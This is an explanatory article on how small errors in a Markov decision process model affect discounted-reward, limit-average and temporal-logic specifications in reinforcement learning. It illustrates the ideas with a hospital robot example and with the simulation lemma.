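# How small changes in a model affect reward and temporal-logic specifications in reinforcement learning

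## Models, objectives and what it means for a specification to be robust

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns how to act by trying actions and observing what follows. The usual mathematical model of the agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, an initial state, and a function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

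A hospital delivery robot starts in a corridor and has two routes to a pharmacy hatch. On the short route, it reaches the hatch with probability 0.90, returns to the corridor with probability 0.08, and falls into a stairwell with probability 0.02. On the long route, it reaches the hatch with probability 0.50 and otherwise stays in the corridor. From the hatch it always returns to the corridor in one step, and once in the stairwell it never leaves. This is an MDP with three states and two distinct actions in the corridor, one for each route.

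A policy is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, from the history so far. Many useful policies depend only on the current state, such as "always take the short route". An MDP and a policy together fix the probability of every finite run, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Under "always take the short route", the run corridor, hatch, corridor, stairwell has probability 0.90 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.018. These products also determine the probabilities of sets of infinite runs, which matter here because the objectives below all concern infinite runs.

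### Where the model and the environment part

Hardly anyone who trains a policy knows P exactly, and the plainest reason is sampling error. The obvious way to estimate P is to try each action N times in each state and record how often each next state follows. *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, a set of university course slides by Jamieson, analyses this procedure. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent samples, a single probability estimated from 1,000 trials is within about 0.043 of its true value with 95% confidence. Making that margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many trials.

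Rare transitions can be missing from an estimated model. If the robot tries the short route 100 times, the chance that it never falls is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Suppose it reaches the hatch 91 times, returns to the corridor 9 times and never falls. The estimated model then has probabilities 0.91, 0.09 and 0 for the short route, so the stairwell is unreachable in that model and poses no risk.

Simulators are another source of error, since a simulator is itself a model. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) notes that a policy trained in a simulator may fail when transferred directly to the real world, and proposes using the simulator to learn how to explore instead. An environment can also change after training, so that even a perfect model goes out of date. *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025) cites limited data and environmental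 disturbances as reasons to plan for the worst member of a set of possible models. That literature calls such models "robust MDPs", where "robust" refers to the planning method and not to the property of specifications defined below.

### Three ways to value a policy

A specification gives every policy in an MDP a value, and the aim is to find a policy whose value is as high as possible. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best achievable. The formulas for the three kinds of specification considered here follow *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021).

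The commonest is the discounted sum of rewards. The designer attaches a number, the reward, to each transition, and picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the rewards along a run, the value of a policy is the expectation of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at step 50 adds only about 0.005 to the total.

The limit-average reward, also called the gain, treats early and late steps alike. If R(T) is the total reward over the first T steps, the value of a policy is the limit of E[R(T)]/T as T grows (formally the lower limit, since the averages may keep oscillating). The two criteria can rank policies in opposite orders. Compare a policy that earns 1 on each of the first 20 steps and nothing afterwards with one that earns nothing for 20 steps and 1 on every later step. At γ = 0.9 the discounted values are 8.78 and 1.22. The limit averages are 0 and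 1. (In both cases rewards may also depend on the history, by way of a small automaton known as a reward machine.)

The third kind of specification uses no rewards. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for properties of infinite runs. Its formulas start from simple statements that are true or false in each state, such as "the robot is at the hatch", and combine them with "and", "or", "not" and a few temporal operators:

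- "Always" (written □ or G). *Always not in the stairwell* holds for a run if the robot is out of the stairwell at every step, forever.
- "Eventually" (◇ or F). *Eventually at the hatch* holds if the robot reaches the hatch at some step, however late.
- "Until" (U). *Tray locked until at the hatch* holds if the tray stays locked at every step before the robot reaches the hatch, and the robot does reach it. A robot that keeps its tray locked forever and never arrives violates the formula.

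LTL also has a "next" operator, for what holds one step later, and its operators can be nested. For example, *always eventually at the hatch* means that the robot comes back to the hatch infinitely often. The value of a policy under an LTL specification is the probability that a run satisfies the formula.

LTL is appealing partly because a formula can stay the same when the environment changes. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, point out that reward values often need retuning for each new environment, whereas "avoid the bad states until you reach the goal" means the same thing everywhere. However, most formulas concern the whole infinite run. An "always" formula like the stairwell one is a safety specification, so every violation shows up after finitely many steps, but no finite stretch of good behaviour proves that the formula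 holds. For an "eventually" formula, a finite run can confirm success but never rule it out. Only formulas with a fixed horizon, such as "the tray is locked now and at the next step", can always be decided from a finite run.

The robot example shows how much the evaluation of the same two policies can depend on the objective. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 each time it arrives at the hatch, and γ is 0.9. The estimated model is the one from the 100 trials above, with the long route estimated exactly.

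| Objective | Short route, true model | Long route, true model | Short route, estimate | Long route, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | 4.52 | 3.45 | 5.00 | 3.45 |
| Limit average | 0 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Probability of "always not in the stairwell" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The zeros in the first column come from repetition. Each attempt at the short route carries a 2% risk of a fall, so the chance of surviving n attempts is 0.98ⁿ, which is below one in a hundred million at n = 1,000 and tends to zero as n grows. The robot therefore eventually falls with probability 1 and delivers nothing afterwards, but most of the discounted sum comes from deliveries made before the fall.

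### Close models and robust specifications

To ask what small errors do, one needs a measure of size. Alur and colleagues compare two MDPs that have the same states, actions, initial state and labels (the record of which simple statements hold in which state). The two are δ-close if

|P(s, a, s′) − P′(s, a, s′)| ≤ δ

for every state s, action a and next state s′. The robot's true model and its estimate differ by 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02 on the three outcomes of the short route, so they are 0.02-close. A transition may have probability 0 in one model and δ in the other, and the two still count as close. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, use nearly the same measure, but let the expected rewards differ by a small amount as well.

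This measure ignores how similar states are to each other. If a robot on a grid always slides one cell further than its model predicts, the error is 1, the largest possible, even though the two cells are neighbours. The choice of measure matters more when states are continuous. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to incorrect system models in stochastic control*, note that when a deterministic system lands slightly off the predicted point, the total variation distance between prediction and truth stays at its maximum however small the offset. Under a weaker notion of convergence, the two do approach each other as the offset shrinks. For finite MDPs these notions of convergence are equivalent.

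Let M be the true model and M′ an estimate of it. A specification is robust if, for every MDP M and every ε > 0, there is some δ > 0 such that whenever M′ is δ-close to M, every optimal policy of M′ is ε-optimal in M. In other words, any policy that is optimal in a good enough estimate performs within ε of the best possible in the real environment.

If the estimated model M′ has several optimal policies, the definition requires every one of them to do well in the true model, because the planner has no basis in M′ for choosing among them. The definition covers only policies that are exactly optimal in M′, while learning algorithms usually return nearly optimal ones.

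More importantly for anyone who has to use the definition, δ may depend on the true model M, which the learner does not know. An estimate within 0.01 of the robot's true model cannot omit the stairwell, because the true probability of a fall is 0.02. So the table above does not by itself disprove robustness. Disproving it requires a true model with misleading estimates arbitrarily close to it. The example of Alur and colleagues provides one using the opposite error, where the estimate contains a slight danger that is absent from the true model. Robustness means that some degree of accuracy is enough, but the robot's owner has only the estimate, and to tell whether 100 trials have achieved that accuracy she needs a bound stated in quantities she knows.

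In signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for real-valued signals, "robustness" usually refers instead to the margin by which a signal satisfies or violates a formula. For example, if a robot must stay at least 1 metre from the wall and its closest approach is 1.4 metres, the margin is 0.4 metres. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015) and *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017) look for policies that maximise robustness in this sense.

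### Three questions about the same error

The phrase "the objective is sensitive to model error" can stand for three different claims, which correspond to three questions:

1. Does the value of a fixed policy change little when the model changes little?
2. Does the best achievable value change little?
3. Does a policy that is optimal in the estimate do well in the true model?

A specification is robust if the answer to question 3 is yes whenever the estimate is close enough. Question 2 is whether the optimal value is continuous. *Robustness to Incorrect Models and Data-Driven Learning in Average-Cost Optimal Stochastic Control* (Kara, Raginsky and Yüksel, 2020) states questions 2 and 3 as separate problems for long-run average cost, as Kara and Yüksel had done for discounted cost. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024) keeps the same division for systems whose state the controller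 only partly observes.

The last row of the robot's table shows why the separation matters. The best achievable probability of staying out of the stairwell is 1 in both the true model and the estimate, so there is no change on question 2. Yet the short route, which is optimal in the estimate (tied with the long one), leads to the stairwell with certainty in the true model. An engineer who compared only the best values would miss this problem.

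The reverse can happen too. If the long route is blocked, the robot has only one policy. The limit average of that policy is 0.48 in the estimate and 0 in the true model, so the best achievable value differs greatly between the two. The answer to question 3 is still yes, trivially, because there is no better policy to miss. So for a given pair of models, the answer to question 2 does not determine the answer to question 3, or vice versa. Someone who has to choose a policy needs a yes to question 3. Someone who has to say in advance how well the chosen policy will perform needs its value in the estimate to be close to its value in the true model, which is question 1.

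A stronger form of Question 1 implies all three guarantees. Suppose there is a single ε such that the value of every policy differs by at most ε between the two models. Then the best values also differ by at most ε. Now let π′ be optimal in the estimate and π* optimal in the true model. Moving π′ from the estimate to the true model lowers its value by at most ε. In the estimate, π′ is at least as good as π*, and the value of π* there is at most ε below its true value. So π′ is at most 2ε worse than π* in the true model. Jamieson uses this argument to obtain all three guarantees for discounted rewards, but the argument itself doesn't depend on discounting. Discounting ensures the premise that small errors in P change the value of every policy by a small amount.

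### The contrast in outline

Discounted rewards are robust, by Kearns and Singh's Simulation Lemma. Limit-average rewards and LTL formulas in general are not, and even simple safety formulas can be sensitive to small errors. Alur and colleagues give an MDP in which an arbitrarily small error makes the planner choose a policy that satisfies an "always" formula with probability 0 where probability 1 was possible. These objectives are sensitive because they depend on the distant future. Kara and colleagues observe that persistent errors at late stages still affect a long-run average, whereas discounting shrinks their effect toward zero. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that vanishing transition probabilities can also change the "recurrent structure", meaning the sets of states among which the process circulates forever. This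 sensitivity also limits learning. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that unless a formula has a fixed finite horizon, no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy after a number of samples bounded in advance in terms of the size of the MDP and the accuracy wanted. Such guarantees can be recovered with extra knowledge, such as a lower bound on the smallest non-zero transition probability, or by changing the objective. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, discount the temporal operators themselves, which removes the sensitivity but also changes what the formula means, since a policy then gets partial credit for delaying a violation.

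## A safety rule that fails under arbitrarily small errors

Littman and colleagues showed that a policy computed in a very accurate model can still fail an LTL formula in the real environment. They used the simplest example of the problem, which has one good state, one bad state and two actions. In the good state, action a1 keeps the agent there with probability p1 and otherwise sends it to the bad state. Action a2 works the same way with probability p2. The agent can't leave the bad state, and the specification is *always good*.

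As on the robot's short route, a risk taken at every step ends in failure with probability 1, however small it is. The two constant policies can therefore only score 0 or 1:

| | Always a1 | Always a2 |
|---|---|---|
| p1 = 1, p2 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p1 = 1, p2 below 1 | 1 | 0 |
| p1 below 1, p2 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| p1 below 1, p2 below 1 | 0 | 0 |

The scores in the table don't depend on how far a probability is below 1. An action that fails once in ten steps and one that fails once in a billion steps both score 0, although the agent lasts ten steps on average with the first and a billion with the second.

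Policies that mix the actions can score in between. If p1 = 1 and p2 = 0.999, a policy that uses a2 once and otherwise uses a1 scores 0.999. With 100 uses of a2 the score is 0.905, and with 1,000 uses it is 0.37. A policy that chooses between the actions with a fair coin toss at every step uses a2 infinitely often, so it scores 0.

Let p1 and p2 each be either 1 or 1 − δ. The four rows of the table then describe four models that are δ-close to one another. Going from the model with p1 = 1 and p2 = 1 − δ to the one with p1 = 1 − δ and p2 = 1 changes which action is safe, and the constant policy that is optimal in one of these two models scores 0 in the other. So no single level of accuracy is enough for every model.

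The definition of robustness requires less than that, since it lets δ depend on the true model, but the specification still fails it. If the true model has p1 = 0.99 and p2 = 1, an estimate within 0.001 of it has p1 at most 0.991, so a1 is also unsafe in the estimate. But the estimate can have p2 = 0.999. Every action then carries a risk of at least 0.1% per step, so every policy scores 0 in the estimate. Since no policy does better, all of them are optimal there, including "always a1". In the true model, "always a1" scores 0 and "always a2" scores 1. Reducing the error in p2 from 0.001 to one in a billion would not change this.

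In this case the estimate no longer separates good policies from bad ones. An engineer who saw the two probabilities, 0.99 and 0.999, would still pick a2 because it lasts ten times as long on average. This is a sensible way to break the tie, but it adds a preference for later failure that the formula doesn't contain. Discounting includes that preference from the start. Such a tie-breaking rule might be enough if ties were the only problem.

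### An estimate in which the fatal action is best

Alur and his co-authors modified the example to remove the tie. Their version has a safe starting state, a bad state, and a second safe state. Neither the bad state nor the second safe state has an exit. In the starting state, action a1 keeps the agent in place with probability p1 and otherwise leads to the bad state. Action a2 leads to the bad state with probability p2 and otherwise to the second safe state. The specification is again to stay in safe states forever.

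In the hospital, the robot in the corridor could wait (a1) or try to dash past the stairwell to a charging room that it never has to leave (a2). In the true model, p1 and p2 are both 1, so waiting is always safe and every dash ends in the stairwell. Waiting forever scores 1 and dashing scores 0.

Suppose the estimate has p1 = p2 = 0.999. A faulty sensor could produce this error. If the robot tries each action 1,000 times, the sensor only has to record one uneventful wait as a fall and one fall as an arrival. Accurate counts would not produce the error, because an event that never happens gets an estimated probability of 0.

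In this estimate, waiting forever scores 0, dashing immediately scores 0.001, and waiting k steps before dashing scores 0.999ᵏ × 0.001, which decreases as k grows. More generally, let V be the best achievable value from the corridor. Dashing gives δ. Waiting one step and then acting optimally gives (1 − δ)V, which is less than V whenever V is positive, so dashing immediately is optimal and V = δ. With δ = 0.001, the best achievable value is 0.001 in the estimate, compared with 1 in the true model, and the only optimal policy is to dash immediately.

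In the true model, that policy is certain to take the robot into the stairwell. Alur and colleagues prove the general result in Theorem 7. There are an MDP and a safety specification such that, for every δ above 0, some δ-close model has no optimal policy that is ε-optimal in the true MDP for any ε below 1. Since the values are probabilities, a loss of 1 is the largest possible. A tie-breaking rule doesn't help, because the estimated model has only one optimal policy.

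A smaller error makes the drop in the best value larger. The best value in the estimate is 0.001 at δ = 0.001 and 10⁻⁶ at δ = 10⁻⁶. It approaches 0 as the estimate approaches the truth, then jumps to 1 when the two coincide. A planner's output of a 0.1% chance of staying safe ought to prompt an engineer to check the model again, but the engineer can't tell from that number alone whether the environment is nearly hopeless or the model is slightly wrong. If the estimate were correct and the robot ran forever, dashing would be the right choice.

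Other errors of the same size lead to quite different answers. Suppose the estimate models the dash correctly but gives a waiting robot a small chance per step of ending up in the charging room and another small chance of ending up in the stairwell. If both chances are 0.0005, a robot that waits forever ends up in the charging room half the time, and the best value is 0.5. If the chances are 0.0009 for the room and 0.0001 for the stairwell, the best value is 0.9. Both estimates are within 0.001 of the true model. The long-run outcome depends on the ratio between the two small probabilities, and an error bound of 0.001 on each doesn't constrain that ratio.

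The same example shows that limit-average rewards are not robust either, as Alur and colleagues note. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in a safe state, its long-run average is 1 if it stays safe forever and 0 if it ever falls into the stairwell, because the steps before a fall don't affect the average. The value of each policy therefore equals its probability of staying safe.

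"Eventually" formulas fail in the mirror image of this. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses an MDP in which the agent must reach a goal. Action a1 keeps the agent at the start with probability p1 and otherwise takes it to the goal. Action a2 takes it to a side room, where it stays at each step with probability p2 and otherwise moves to the goal. Suppose the true model has p1 = 1 and p2 = 0.9. An agent that always picks a1 then never reaches the goal, while one that picks a2 reaches it with probability 1. If the estimated model has p1 = 0.999, a1 has a 0.1% chance of reaching the goal at every step, so an agent that repeats it forever also succeeds with probability 1. "Always a1" is therefore tied for optimal in the estimated model, with a value of 1, although its true value is 0.

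### How a negligible risk becomes a certainty

All these failures have the same cause. If each step carries an independent risk δ, the chance of surviving T steps is (1 − δ)ᵀ. For a fixed T, this is a smooth function of δ that equals 1 at δ = 0 and falls by about Tδ when δ is small. The fall is steeper for larger T, and over an infinite run the chance of survival drops from 1 to 0 for any positive δ, however small.

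| Risk per step | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ | below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ | 0 |
| 1 in a million | 0.999 | 0.37 | below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ | 0 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent's chance of survival depends on the product δT. When δT is well below 1, the agent almost certainly survives. The chance falls to about 0.37 (1/e) when δT is 1, and to about 0.00005 when it is 10.

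A risk can recur forever without making failure certain, but only if it shrinks fast enough. If the risk at step t is 1/t², starting from t = 2, the chance of surviving forever is exactly one half. But the transition probabilities of an MDP are fixed, so the risk of a given action never shrinks. A policy can reduce the risk over time only by choosing the dangerous action less and less often.

In each of these examples, the error changes a probability from exactly 0 to a positive number. Errors that neither create nor remove transitions are a separate, milder case.

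### Deployments that end

One objection is that no robot runs forever. Jothimurugan and colleagues say that in practice it is often enough to fix a horizon in advance and judge satisfaction only on the steps up to it. They consider this suitable for reaching targets and for safety over a bounded period. The formula then converts easily into a reward of 1 at the end of the period if the agent has satisfied it and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is exactly the probability of satisfaction. Learning guarantees for finite-horizon rewards therefore apply to the formula too, which agrees with the proof by Yang and colleagues that every finite-horizon formula is learnable from a bounded number of samples.

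A finite horizon also restores robustness. If the same policy runs in two δ-close models with n states, and we match the random outcomes as closely as possible, the two runs diverge with probability at most nδ/2 at each step, and so at most Tnδ/2 over T steps. The value of every policy therefore differs by at most Tnδ/2 between the models. As the previous section explained, a policy that is optimal in the estimated model then loses at most twice as much, Tnδ, in the true model. The robot's owner knows T and n, so she can work out the accuracy she needs without knowing the true probabilities.

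The accuracy she needs increases with the length of the deployment. For three states, a million steps and a loss of at most 0.01, the bound requires δ of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A controller that makes ten decisions a second reaches a million steps in only about 28 hours, and a fleet of a thousand such robots together takes that many in under two minutes.

The bound is a worst case, but the robot in the corridor shows that the original failure can persist with a finite horizon. With a horizon of T steps and an error of 0.001, waiting throughout scores 0.999ᵀ in the estimate, while dashing still scores 0.001. Waiting scores higher up to T = 6,904. From 6,905 steps on, or eleven and a half minutes at ten decisions a second, dashing is optimal again. In a deployment of 10,000 steps, a robot that follows this estimate therefore still dashes into the stairwell, although waiting would have been completely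 safe. An error below about 0.0007 would prevent this. With an error of one in a million, dashing becomes optimal at about 13.8 million steps, or sixteen days.

The opposite error, a real risk that is missing from the estimate, also becomes costly long before infinity. Go back to the two-action example and let a1 be perfectly safe while a2 fails once in a million steps. A thousand trials of a2 will almost certainly show no failure, and the estimate then has both actions as perfectly safe. If the planner happens to pick a2, the agent loses 0.001 over a run of 1,000 steps, which hardly matters. Over a million steps it loses 0.63. The finite-horizon objection is right for the short run and gives little comfort for the long one. (How many trials it takes to find such a risk is a question about learning.)

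The designer also has to choose the horizon, and nothing that happens after it affects the value. If the horizon is 1,000 steps, a robot that rolls onto a steep ramp at step 999 and reaches the stairwell at step 1,001 still satisfies the formula. The designer can require the run to end in a state from which the robot can stay safe forever, but that condition is again about infinite runs and is just as sensitive to small errors.

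Some tasks also lose their meaning when the run is cut off. In their work on discounted LTL, Alur and colleagues give the example of *always eventually p* and *eventually always p*. On an infinite run, a robot satisfies *always eventually at the hatch* if it keeps returning to the hatch, and *eventually always at the hatch* only if it arrives and stays for good. On a finite run, both formulas mean only that the robot is at the hatch at the last step. A rule like "always stay out of the stairwell" keeps its meaning, since its bounded version is the same rule for a limited time. The loss matters for a patrol or a delivery service, and Jothimurugan and colleagues themselves give repeated monitoring of an area as an example of a task with no natural horizon.

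The objectors also have some practical evidence. Alur and his co-authors acknowledge that existing algorithms for learning from LTL have worked well in practice, even in continuous-state environments, and suggest that realistic MDPs may have additional structure that makes learning possible. They prove that a bad case exists at every level of accuracy, but not how often an engineer will meet one. Still, an engineer who relies on such structure needs to know what it is, because a policy with a one-in-a-million risk at every step would probably also succeed in tests of a few thousand steps.

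## Why discounted rewards tolerate model error

Suppose the robot in the corridor plans with the same faulty estimate as before, in which waiting carries a risk of 0.001 per step and a dash succeeds with probability 0.001. The only change is that its objective is no longer the "always" formula but a reward of 1 for every step it spends in a safe state, discounted at γ = 0.99. Under the faulty estimate, waiting forever is worth 91% of the maximum value and dashing about 1%. The planner therefore waits, which is also the right choice in the true model.

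The general result behind this is the Simulation Lemma of Kearns and Singh. Later authors simplified it to a version that can be proved in a few lines.

### The simulation lemma

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and consider a fixed policy that depends only on the current state. Let V(s) be the policy's discounted value from state s in the true model, and V̂(s) its value in the estimated model. Both values are at least 0 and at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

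The lemma measures model error by the L1 distance, which adds up the errors in all the next-state probabilities for one state and action. For the short route in the robot's first estimate, the errors were 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, so the distance is 0.04. In δ-close models with n states it is at most nδ. If the distance is at most ε for every state and action, then

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γε / (2(1−γ)²).

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out the standard proof. It starts from the Bellman equations, which split a value into the reward now and the discounted value of the next state:

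V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s, s′) V(s′)

V̂(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P̂(s, s′) V̂(s′)

Here P(s, s′) and P̂(s, s′) are the probabilities of moving from s to s′ under the policy. Subtracting the second equation from the first, and adding and subtracting γ Σ P̂(s, s′) V(s′), gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s, s′) − P̂(s, s′)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s, s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)].

The first sum is the effect of one wrong transition. Its bracketed terms add up to zero, so subtracting the same constant from every V(s′) does not change the sum. Subtracting the midpoint of the possible values, 1/(2(1−γ)), leaves each term with an absolute value of at most 1/(2(1−γ)) in place of V(s′). The first sum therefore contributes at most b = γε/(2(1−γ)).

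The second sum is the gap that remains from the next state onwards. If D is the largest gap in any state, it contributes at most γD. So D ≤ b + γD, and substituting this inequality into itself again and again gives

D ≤ b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1−γ),

which is the bound.

One factor of 1/(1−γ) arises because a single wrong transition can reduce the return by up to that much, and the other because a wrong transition can happen at every step. An error of up to ε′ in the rewards adds only ε′/(1−γ). *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that errors in rewards matter less than errors in transitions.

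The survey also notes that the lemma is limited because its bound uses the largest error over all states and actions, while a model learned from data is usually accurate only where there were data. A second version uses the error measured on the experience of the policy that collected the data, and adds a term for how far the new policy departs from that policy. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) unrolls the Bellman equations to show that the gap in value is an expected discounted sum of one-step errors along a run in the true environment. An error in a state that the policy reaches rarely, or only late, therefore has little effect.

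The lemma bounds the gap between a policy's values in the two models. By the argument in the first section, a policy that is optimal in the estimated model loses, in the true model, at most twice this gap, and so at most γε/(1−γ)². If the planner's policy is only within η of optimal in the estimated model, the loss grows by at most η.

The accuracy this requires depends only on quantities the robot's owner knows: γ, the acceptable loss and, for errors in single probabilities, the number of states.

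### How accurate the model has to be

Multiplying values by 1−γ puts them on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever γ is. On that scale, the loss is at most γε/(1−γ). For a loss of at most 0.01:

| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Largest allowed ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

For an action with two possible outcomes, an L1 distance of 10⁻⁴ is an error of 0.00005 in each probability. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that accuracy with 95% confidence only after more than 700 million trials. Both the inequality and the lemma are worst-case bounds, so a planner will often do well with far less data, but the lemma alone doesn't guarantee this.

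The original lemma was much stricter. Kearns and Singh allowed an error in each probability proportional to the square of ε/(NTG), where ε is now the acceptable error in value, N the number of states, T a planning horizon and G the largest possible return over T steps. With two states, γ = 0.99 and the same loss of 0.01, the allowed error is roughly 10⁻¹¹, and a constant factor lowers it further. They wanted a learning algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the horizon and the number of states, so any polynomial was enough.

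The modern bound is still loose when errors are large. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1 it allows a gap of 495 between two values that can't exceed 100. Lobel and Parr trace this to the recursion, which in effect lets the estimate misplace a further ε/2 of the probability at every step until it has misplaced more than all of it. They track the overlap between the two distributions over states instead. After t steps the overlap is at least (1−ε/2)ᵗ, and this leads to the bound

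|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε/2)),

which is 83 in the same example. For small errors the two bounds nearly coincide, so the table above hardly changes. Nor can a better proof improve on this one, because Lobel and Parr give a pair of two-state models whose values differ by exactly this amount. One state pays 1 per step and the other pays nothing, and the only difference between the models is a small chance of falling from the first into the second for good.

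### The two-action example with a reward

That pair is the two-action example of the previous section, with a reward of 1 for every step in the good state. If the chosen action fails with probability δ per step, the agent is still in the good state after t steps with probability (1−δ)ᵗ. Its discounted value is the sum of γᵗ(1−δ)ᵗ over all t, and on the scale from 0 to 1 this is

(1−γ) / (1−γ+γδ).

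| Risk per step | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.999999 | Probability of "always good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 0.99999 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.991 | 0.910 | 0.500 | 0.0010 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.917 | 0.503 | 0.091 | 0.0001 | 0 |

The discounted columns fall gradually, unlike the last column, so a slightly wrong estimate of the risk produces a slightly wrong value. Discounting also breaks the previous section's tie between an action that fails once in 100 steps and one that fails once in 1,000. At γ = 0.99 their values are 0.503 and 0.910, so the planner picks the safer one without a special rule.

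From left to right, the discounted columns approach the last column. Near zero risk, the value falls at a rate of γ/(1−γ) per unit of risk, which is 99 at γ = 0.99 and about a million at γ = 0.999999. This rate is finite for every γ below 1, but no single level of model accuracy is enough for all such γ.

### Where the tolerance comes from

Lobel and Parr recall a standard way to interpret the discount factor γ, as a constant chance, 1−γ, that the run ends after each step. The value in the table is then the probability that the agent is still in the good state when the run ends. A discounted objective is therefore equivalent to a deployment of random length, averaging 1/(1−γ) steps.

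The tolerance comes from giving little weight to rewards far in the future. Kearns and Singh calculate the number of steps after which the remaining discounted rewards can add no more than a chosen amount. At γ = 0.99, rewards after step 461 add up to at most 1% of the maximum value. A controller that makes ten decisions a second reaches that step in 46 seconds, so a robot that falls into the stairwell after a minute loses almost no discounted reward. To give real weight to a full day at that rate, the designer needs a γ of about 0.999999, and the guaranteed tolerance is then the 10⁻⁸ in the last row of the first table.

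Total reward over a fixed number of steps, without discounting, has a similar error bound. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) bounds the error over T steps by T(T−1)/2 times the total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance ε. For 100 steps this is 2,475ε, compared with 4,950ε from the lemma at γ = 0.99. The error can indeed grow quadratically with T, again when each step has a small chance of entering a state with no reward and no exit.

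The fatal dash also becomes optimal under discounting if γ is close enough to 1. In the estimate with δ = 0.001, this happens once 1−γ is below about δ², which corresponds to an average run of about a million steps. With the formula and a fixed horizon, 6,905 steps were enough to make dashing optimal. Discounting requires a longer average run because some runs of random length are short, and a waiting robot survives those.

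Robustness of this kind protects the discounted value, which isn't the same as keeping the robot out of the stairwell. With the delivery robot of the first section, which earns 1 per delivery, the short route is optimal in the true model for every γ below about 0.976. An engineer who plans with a perfect model at γ = 0.9 therefore gets a robot that is certain to fall eventually. At γ = 0.99 the long route is better, with a value of 33.4 against 23.3. But in the estimate built from 100 trials without a fall, the short route is worth 47.9, so the planner chooses it anyway. Raising γ makes the fall count for more, and it also raises the accuracy that the model needs. (Whether any discounted reward can stand in for the rule "never enter the stairwell" is a separate question.)

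### Planning with a lower discount factor than the task's

A lower γ tolerates larger model errors, so a planner with a poor model might do better by planning with a lower γ than the one in the objective. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, found that this is often true, even when the resulting policy is judged by the objective's γ.

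Their explanation is overfitting. For known rewards, they count the policies that are optimal under at least one choice of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one such policy, barring ties, because only the immediate reward matters. As γ rises, no policy drops out of this set. In an MDP with ten states and two actions, the set contains at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies when γ is near 1, unless the highest reward is available in every state. A planner with a high γ therefore chooses from a larger set, and with little data it is more likely to choose a policy that looks good only because of errors in the estimated transition probabilities.

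They also bound the loss. Write H for the planner's horizon 1/(1−γ) and H* for the task's. With m samples of each action in each state and rewards of at most 1, the loss is, with high probability, at most

(H* − H) + 2H² √(L/2m),

where L grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. The first term is the cost of ignoring late rewards and the second the cost of the wrong model. Lengthening the horizon shrinks the first and increases the second, so the best H may lie in between, and it increases with the amount of data. The bound is too loose for choosing γ directly. For ten states, two actions, a task discount of 0.99 and 100,000 samples of each action, the smallest loss it guarantees is about 85 out of a possible 100.

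The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and his co-authors generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions, estimated each from 5 to 50 short runs, and evaluated the resulting policies at γ = 0.99. The best planning discount averaged well below 0.99 at every data size and rose with more data. Choosing γ by cross-validation, which computes policies from part of the data and tests them on the rest, worked nearly as well as the best fixed γ at each data size. They warn that a small test set can make a short-sighted policy look better than it is.

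Lowering the discount factor can also be seen as a way to allow for error in the model. Suppose that, whatever the action, the next state is drawn uniformly at random with probability c and otherwise follows the estimated model. The random draw adds the same amount to the value of every action, so the optimal policy is the one for the estimated model with discount factor (1−c)γ instead of γ. Planning with a discount factor of 0.9 for a task with a discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a c of about 9%.

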